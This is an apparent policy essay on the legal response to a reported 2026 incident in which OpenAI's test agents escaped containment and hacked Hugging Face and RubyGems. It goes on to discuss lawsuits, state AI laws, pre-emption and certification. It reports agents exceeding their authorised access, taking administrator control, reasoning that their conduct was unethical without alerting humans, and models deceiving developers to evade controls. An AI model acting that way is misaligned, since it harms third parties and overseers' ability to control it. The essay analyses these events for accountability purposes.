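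The practice seems to be widespread. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. This supports OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out for an industry-wide problem. It also means that comparing OpenAI with its rivals would not have warned an investor or customer.

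Ordinary cyber policies cover the kind of damage that was disclosed, so the size of the loss does not explain the absence of insurers. But to price the risk, an insurer would have had to inspect an internal system that OpenAI was not monitoring properly. Customers had no reason to leave before they heard about the breach, and even then it had not harmed ChatGPT's users. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. If growth has stalled, competition is a more likely cause than the breach, because ChatGPT was losing market share long before July.

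Once the attack began, none of these parties had time to respond, so Hugging Face had to defend itself. LASST quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

### What OpenAI changed

Within weeks, OpenAI paused some training, extended monitoring to all training and testing, and notified dozens of organisations whose systems its agents might have affected. On 26 August it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with the technical report and a separate investigation by METR. OpenAI's plan includes stronger barriers around research systems, regular automated attempts to break them, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a process for a central team to respond to incidents.

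Outsiders learned things from METR's investigation that they could not have learned from the attack alone. According to Bot Mutiny's account of LASST's complaint, METR found that some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning, and that they had not tried to notify humans. The finding suggests that monitoring models' reasoning could have caught the problem, at least while models write such thoughts down.

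OpenAI announced its plan a month before LASST sued and almost three months before California did, so neither lawsuit prompted it. The prospect of lawsuits could have contributed, and California opened a formal investigation in August. But OpenAI also had reasons to act that had nothing to do with legal threats. Its agents had taken control of some of its own systems, it was preparing a model that might cross its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the breach had embarrassed it in front of the industry.

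Those motives may fade. Once the publicity ends, OpenAI can relax an internal practice unless a court order or an enforceable agreement, like the one it signed with California in 2025, forbids it.

### LASST's suit

LASST sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that they violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing computers without permission. It is seeking an injunction but not damages.

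The Act lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers. It therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge an unlawful business practice if it cost them money or property. That law does not offer private plaintiffs damages, which partly explains why LASST seeks none. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil-society groups and the public about the breach. In a doctors' association's 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time could count as such a loss. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI accidents is part of LASST's normal work.

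The harder issue is what OpenAI knew. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but LASST still has to prove the knowledge that the anti-hacking law requires. The July outage is good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were misusing its own systems, but weaker evidence that anyone knew they would attack another company.

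The injunction might also achieve less than LASST hopes. One part would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, which the law already forbids. If OpenAI lost control of its agents again, it could argue that it had not acted knowingly and so had not broken the order. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would still push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. A more useful order would require specific precautions, such as monitoring every test, but a judge would then have to choose them.

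OpenAI and other technology leaders had signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. In its most interesting argument, LASST presents the problem of externalities as a legal claim. It calls it fundamentally unfair for OpenAI to create a danger and leave other people to pay for protection against it.

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it is not a party to the suit. Bot Mutiny reports that Whitmer told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. A company in its position might think its losses too small to justify years of litigation, or not want to reveal its security weaknesses in court. It might also depend on good relations with large developers, or prefer a private settlement. Any of these would be a sensible business reason not to sue, but if the best-placed victim stays out, the law's deterrent effect depends on people with weaker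 claims or on public officials.

OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident and says it has taken several steps in response, but it calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

### The states' response

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI before LASST sued, saying that the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises the letter.

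OpenAI did not have to stop testing, because the letter was not a court order. The demand to preserve records had more legal force because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after learning that a lawsuit is likely. The coalition included states from Alaska to Florida but not California, which ran its own investigation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says it received mostly public or redacted material, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The dispute was unresolved when California sued on 16 November.

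If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI voluntarily gave METR more revealing evidence than it gave California under a subpoena, possibly because METR was helping to explain an accident while the state was building a case. That is understandable from OpenAI's point of view, but it lets the company decide which outsiders see the most important records. A judge can now order fuller disclosure.

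California's first main claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Its second is that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about those tests. The state does not have to show that it lost money, so it avoids LASST's problem with standing.

On the nuisance claim, the two sides are likely to argue about whether the attack was foreseeable. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the earlier escapes support that view, although OpenAI can point to the unknown flaw. The state must also persuade the court that unsafe testing interfered with a right the public shares, and not only with Hugging Face's property. It argues that another loss of control could threaten any product or service that uses a computer or the internet.

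California's courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, but slowly. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies didn't agree to pay $305 million until 2019. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner, but even if a final judgment took only a quarter as long as the lead paint case, developers would have released several generations of AI models by then.

The deception claim may be easier to prove because it depends on comparing OpenAI's statements with its conduct. If OpenAI said it constantly monitored tests when it did not, it cannot easily describe that statement as a plan that later changed. But, as in Florida's case, winning on this claim alone might change only what OpenAI says, so the order to change its practices would matter more for safety.

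Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to being singled out. That objection is about fairness and does not address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the merits had been reported in either suit.

### How large the penalties could be

California is asking for an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and an order to hand over profits from unlawful conduct. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table compares the fines under three possible interpretations with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The number of misled people is invented.

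| If each of these is one violation | Number | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | About 2 minutes |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | About 18 minutes |
| A person whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion | About 18 days |

Courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation, so total penalties can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an amount equal to a little over two days of OpenAI's current revenue.

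Whether such a fine would deter carelessness depends on the cost of the missing precaution. If the unmonitored tests had used $100 million of computing power (an invented figure), monitoring them would have cost another $20 million, based on OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent. A company certain to pay a $1.75 million fine would still save money by skipping the monitoring. If the fine were $2.5 billion, monitoring would save the company money if it reduced the chance of having to pay by even one percentage point.

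Disgorgement is harder to estimate. OpenAI did not sell the internal model that did most of the damage, so the state would have to connect the unsafe tests to profits made elsewhere, perhaps from products that the company developed faster as a result. Any fine or disgorged profits would go to the state, so Hugging Face would need its own claim or a settlement to recover its losses.

### What came from AI-specific law

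Most of the legal response would have been possible without any AI statute. California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, and LASST relies on a general anti-hacking law. The subpoena and the other states' letter came from officials who enforce general consumer law.

AB 316 is the clearest exception, so the help it gives LASST should not be counted as part of the baseline. That help is probably modest, because a company that built the agents, chose their tasks and switched off their safeguards would struggle to blame the agents even without AB 316.

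SB 53 had been in force for six months when the attack took place. Besides setting rules on whistleblowers and safety frameworks, it requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state. Whether this breach qualified is debatable, because the law's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, though another category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. SB 53 may have made OpenAI more willing to disclose what happened, and that pressure would be absent without AI-specific regulation.

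OpenAI may also have made some of its reforms to head off new legislation. Calls for federal intervention were growing by late September, and the White House accord followed on the day LASST sued. A developer confident that Congress would never act would have had less reason to make visible changes.

### Whether the baseline worked

On a favourable reading, a near miss produced the right response. Nobody is known to have died, and Hugging Face's disclosed losses were limited. Within five months OpenAI had published an unusually detailed account, let METR investigate, started monitoring work it had previously left unwatched and held back a model that failed its alignment tests. Courts were considering whether to impose further changes. A regulator might have taken longer to write a rule about containing agents, and before July it might not have known it needed one.

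On an unfavourable reading, every outside restraint took effect after the agents had broken in. OpenAI had not turned on the alarms, even though it had the technology to detect the attack, a safety framework and 45 days to notice that its agents could reach the internet. It had also given public assurances about its testing, and it faced possible lawsuits and a loss of reputation.

The earlier incidents help decide between these readings. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, but the attack came to light only after the Hugging Face breach. It was also a near miss, and it led to no public report, lawsuit or known reform at the time. Learning from accidents requires someone to notice them and trace them to the right company, which happened here only after agents attacked a technically skilled company that detected the intrusion.

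Suppose each escape has a 10 per cent chance of being noticed and traced to the developer. The chance that five independent escapes all go untraced is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. In that case, the developer would probably face no outside pressure before a sixth escape, which might be far more harmful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky its agents hit another AI company rather than ordinary people.

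The favourable reading is therefore right about how OpenAI behaved once its responsibility was public, but the unfavourable one is right about prevention. Under the baseline, a small, traceable accident led to better precautions at one company. The baseline would give much less protection if the first accident anyone traced were a catastrophe, or if the next developer to lose control of its agents had not adopted OpenAI's reforms.

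## How measurable rules would change the baseline

California already had a frontier AI law in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the breach. Defenders of proxy-based rules can still argue that such a law is better than nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. The baseline gives little assurance.
2. A proxy-based rule adds some.
3. Adding the rule does not weaken the restraints that were already there.

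Compliance costs aside, a rule that adds assurance without weakening other restraints is better than no regulation, however good the baseline is. But a rule that removes an existing restraint could make the public less safe even when the baseline is poor, because a restraint that gives outsiders little assurance, such as the fear of lawsuits, can still deter carelessness.

Suppose the baseline would prevent 30 of every 100 serious accidents and a new rule would prevent ten others, making 40. If the rule also gave developers a legal defence that halved the baseline's effect, the total would fall to 25, five fewer than with no rule. The rule is worth having as long as the baseline loses less than a third of its effect. Defenders therefore do not need the third premise in full, provided the rule prevents more accidents than the weakened baseline fails to prevent.

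### What the current laws require

Most of SB 53's duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If these companies materially change their framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

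New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must also register with the state and pay for the office that administers the law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

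The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office.

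| Law | Threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
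| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in about ten minutes, $3 million in about half an hour, and 3 per cent of its annual turnover, the European maximum, in 11 days. A state could claim for several violations at once, but it would need 1,500 of them at $1 million each to match that maximum.

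In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law. It requires independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Voluntary practices with legal force

These laws mostly require what careful developers already did. A company still chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, but California can now penalise it for ignoring them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Gallagher objects that the companies still write the standards and check their own compliance. In accounting, by contrast, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

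SB 53 also strengthens the law on deception by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. The state does not have to find customers who read the framework and cared about it, a requirement that would be a serious obstacle in an ordinary deception case. However, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

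That exception and the vagueness of the frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion. When the Midas Project alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated SB 53, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide who was right.

Before July 2026, the most obvious gap in the baseline was that nobody outside OpenAI had a way to learn about the earlier escapes. SB 53's duty to report incidents could fill that gap, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if its conduct shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

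*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A better definition would include any case in which a model under test reaches an outside system without permission. Many such cases would be harmless, so this is still a proxy, but a developer can check for it and it occurs before a catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' May attack on RubyGems once the company discovered it. The requirement would not help if a developer failed to notice an incident, so it would work best alongside a duty to monitor tests.

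### What a rule can add

A rule can make negligence easier to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had promised in its framework to block requests for malicious code, then switched off the filter to save money. Without AI-specific regulation, the family could use the promise to show that the developer knew of the danger. Under SB 53, they could also argue that the developer broke the law.

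The developer would reply that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, not to protect hospitals. The family could point to the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Judges have long used safety statutes to decide negligence cases about roads and factories, but there is no reported ruling on whether breaching a frontier AI law proves negligence. The RAISE Act does not let victims sue over a violation, though they could still cite one in an ordinary negligence case.

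Insurers could use incident reports to estimate how often tests go wrong. The best evidence for this comes from cyber insurance. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and other states followed. These laws gave insurers a record of one kind of loss and businesses a reason to buy cover. But California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. With so few frontier developers, an insurer might learn from these totals how risky the industry is, but not which company deserves a lower premium.

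Investors and the public need facts they can compare, such as the pounds of each toxic chemical that American factories must report releasing. James Hamilton found that when the government first published these figures in 1989, the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Reported releases then fell substantially, partly because companies changed how they measured them.

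Safety frameworks are much harder to compare because each company chooses its own thresholds and can redact trade secrets and security details. Some evidence suggests that legal deadlines lead AI developers to publish more. For example, Meta released a fuller framework when several laws required one. But there is no good evidence yet that investors or customers have used such documents to punish a careless developer.

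A rule can also restrain companies that would otherwise promise nothing. Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Gallagher reports that xAI published its first complete framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. xAI paid no fine for the delay, but a large developer that misses a deadline under SB 53 can be fined.

Both state laws require smaller frontier developers to report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up with no product to sell could train a dangerous model, hide an accident, and face no fine under either law for hiding it. The amount of computing it uses would be a better measure of the danger than its revenue.

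A fixed computing threshold can miss new kinds of frontier model or come to include routine ones, as critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, warned (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### Compliance as a defence

A developer that has followed the rules will cite its compliance as a defense in court. Compliance helps under ordinary American tort law, though Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat it as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A car maker, for example, can meet every federal standard and still lose a negligence case if a reasonable company would have done more.

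Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act changes this. Both state that their duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's existing right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. A certificate or a published test result might still impress a jury, but no AI case yet shows how much difference this makes.

Legislators can weaken liability without granting a formal defence, by offering transparency instead of stronger liability. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The Carnegie Endowment found a similar shift towards transparency in several states after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. This evidence comes from AI, but it concerns liability that legislators might have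 added, and injured people kept the rights they already had.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law (pre-emption). If Congress overrode only state AI laws, developers in the states that have them would return roughly to the baseline. If it also barred injured people from suing under state tort law, those developers would face less restraint than at the baseline.

Federal regulation can block state tort claims, as it has for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device in advance, and a 1976 statute stopped states from imposing different requirements. The Supreme Court held that the statute also barred the patient's tort claims. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a claim over a drug's warning label because Congress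 had not passed a similar provision for drugs. The outcomes depended more on the wording of the statutes than on how dangerous the products were.

The device rule at least replaced lawsuits with a demanding review. The Supreme Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. A federal AI law that blocked lawsuits and required only a published document would give the public much less.

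Congress could still pre-empt state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on many of them in 2025, but the Senate removed it. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI, even though several states are converging on published frameworks.

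KPMG (2026) warns that Executive Order 14365 could also lead to challenges to state laws. The president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the administration would need a court or Congress to agree. Companies can also challenge state laws. Sokhansanj explains that xAI has sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. A ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53's publication duties, but it would not affect tort law.

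### Effort that follows the measurement

Companies may move effort from unmeasured precautions to measured ones. If writing the reports a law requires occupies ten people on a safety team of 50, and the company does not replace them, a fifth fewer people are left for other safety work. A 2025 article in AI Frontiers warns that the result could be "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer.

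Car manufacturers, for example, improved their designs after the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in 2012 that struck the front corner of a car on the driver's side. But when the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings in 2016, only one performed as well. The test had still made drivers safer, and the institute responded by rating the passenger side too.

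There is some evidence of the same behaviour in AI. Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 is thinner than its voluntary policy, and Anthropic dropped its automatic pause a month after the law took effect. Its leaders blamed competition, however, so SB 53 may not have contributed. At xAI, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent on the lying test, where the company's limit was 50. xAI may have aimed for the limit or reached that score by chance. Outsiders can't tell in either case how much safety work the company would have done without the measurement.

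### Confidence in a passed test

The public may also trust a measurement more than it deserves. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high credit ratings, so many investors treated the ratings as proof of safety. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

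No study has shown that a frontier AI law made people too trusting. California does not certify that a model is safe, so a published framework is less likely to mislead people than government approval would be. The risk of too much trust would grow if officials started approving models based on a few tests. Customers might stop asking questions, and the developer could cite the approval after an accident.

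### Certification in exchange for legal protection

A 2025 proposal by Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, would explicitly offer developers protection from liability in return for accepting regulation. Government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified companies would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have offered developers similar protection for meeting third-party standards.

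The best argument for the proposal is that private certifiers could change their methods faster than a legislature could change the law. They could examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally. They could also pass safety information between rivals, which might break antitrust law if the companies did it directly. Unlike a court, a good certifier could give assurance before anyone was hurt.

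The main objection is that developers would gain one reason to be careful, certification, but lose another, liability. Suppose courts make a developer pay 30 per cent of the harm from misuse. The developer would install a $20 million filter that prevents an expected $100 million of harm, because it would save $30 million in damages. Human review of suspicious accounts would prevent another $100 million of harm but cost $40 million, so the developer would not pay for it. With full legal protection, neither precaution would reduce the damages it owed, and the developer might take only the precautions the certifier required. Compared with liability, the public would be better off if the certifier required both and worse off if it required neither.

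Victims would lose as well. In the hospital case, the patient's family could not recover damages from a certified developer, even if its certifier had overlooked an obvious weakness. But the protection would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach, because no customer misused the model. For such accidents, which became the most visible risk in July 2026, certification could add checks without removing liability.

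Competition between certifiers is the most doubtful part of the design, because developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but evidence from another industry suggests that they would have to be strong. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Government could use the same method for AI certifiers, but developers could then no longer choose their own.

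Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect compliant developers from lawsuits, but urge caution. One cautious version would presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care, but a victim could overturn that presumption with evidence that the certifier had missed something important. Developers would gain less from joining, but they would still have a reason to look for dangers not on the certifier's list.

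### What would count against each view

| View | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Proxy-based rules are better than no regulation | Courts dismiss strong claims because a developer complied, or developers cut precautions that the rules do not measure |
| Poor proxies do more harm than good | Compulsory reports reveal escapes that outsiders would have missed, and developers fix the causes |
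| Certification justifies protection from lawsuits | Certifiers relax their standards to win customers, or certified models cause as much harm through misuse as others |
| Developers should remain fully liable for misuse | Certified developers take expensive precautions that liable ones skip, and fewer people are hurt |

The existing state laws test the first two views fairly well because they add duties while leaving tort claims intact. The evidence so far suggests that the third premise mostly holds for these laws in court. The main doubt is whether they divert effort from better precautions. A federal law that barred tort claims would need a much stronger justification.

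California must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, and New York from 2028. The reports could show whether the laws reveal anything new, but a low count could mean that developers had become more careful or that their agents were still escaping in ways the laws do not require them to report.
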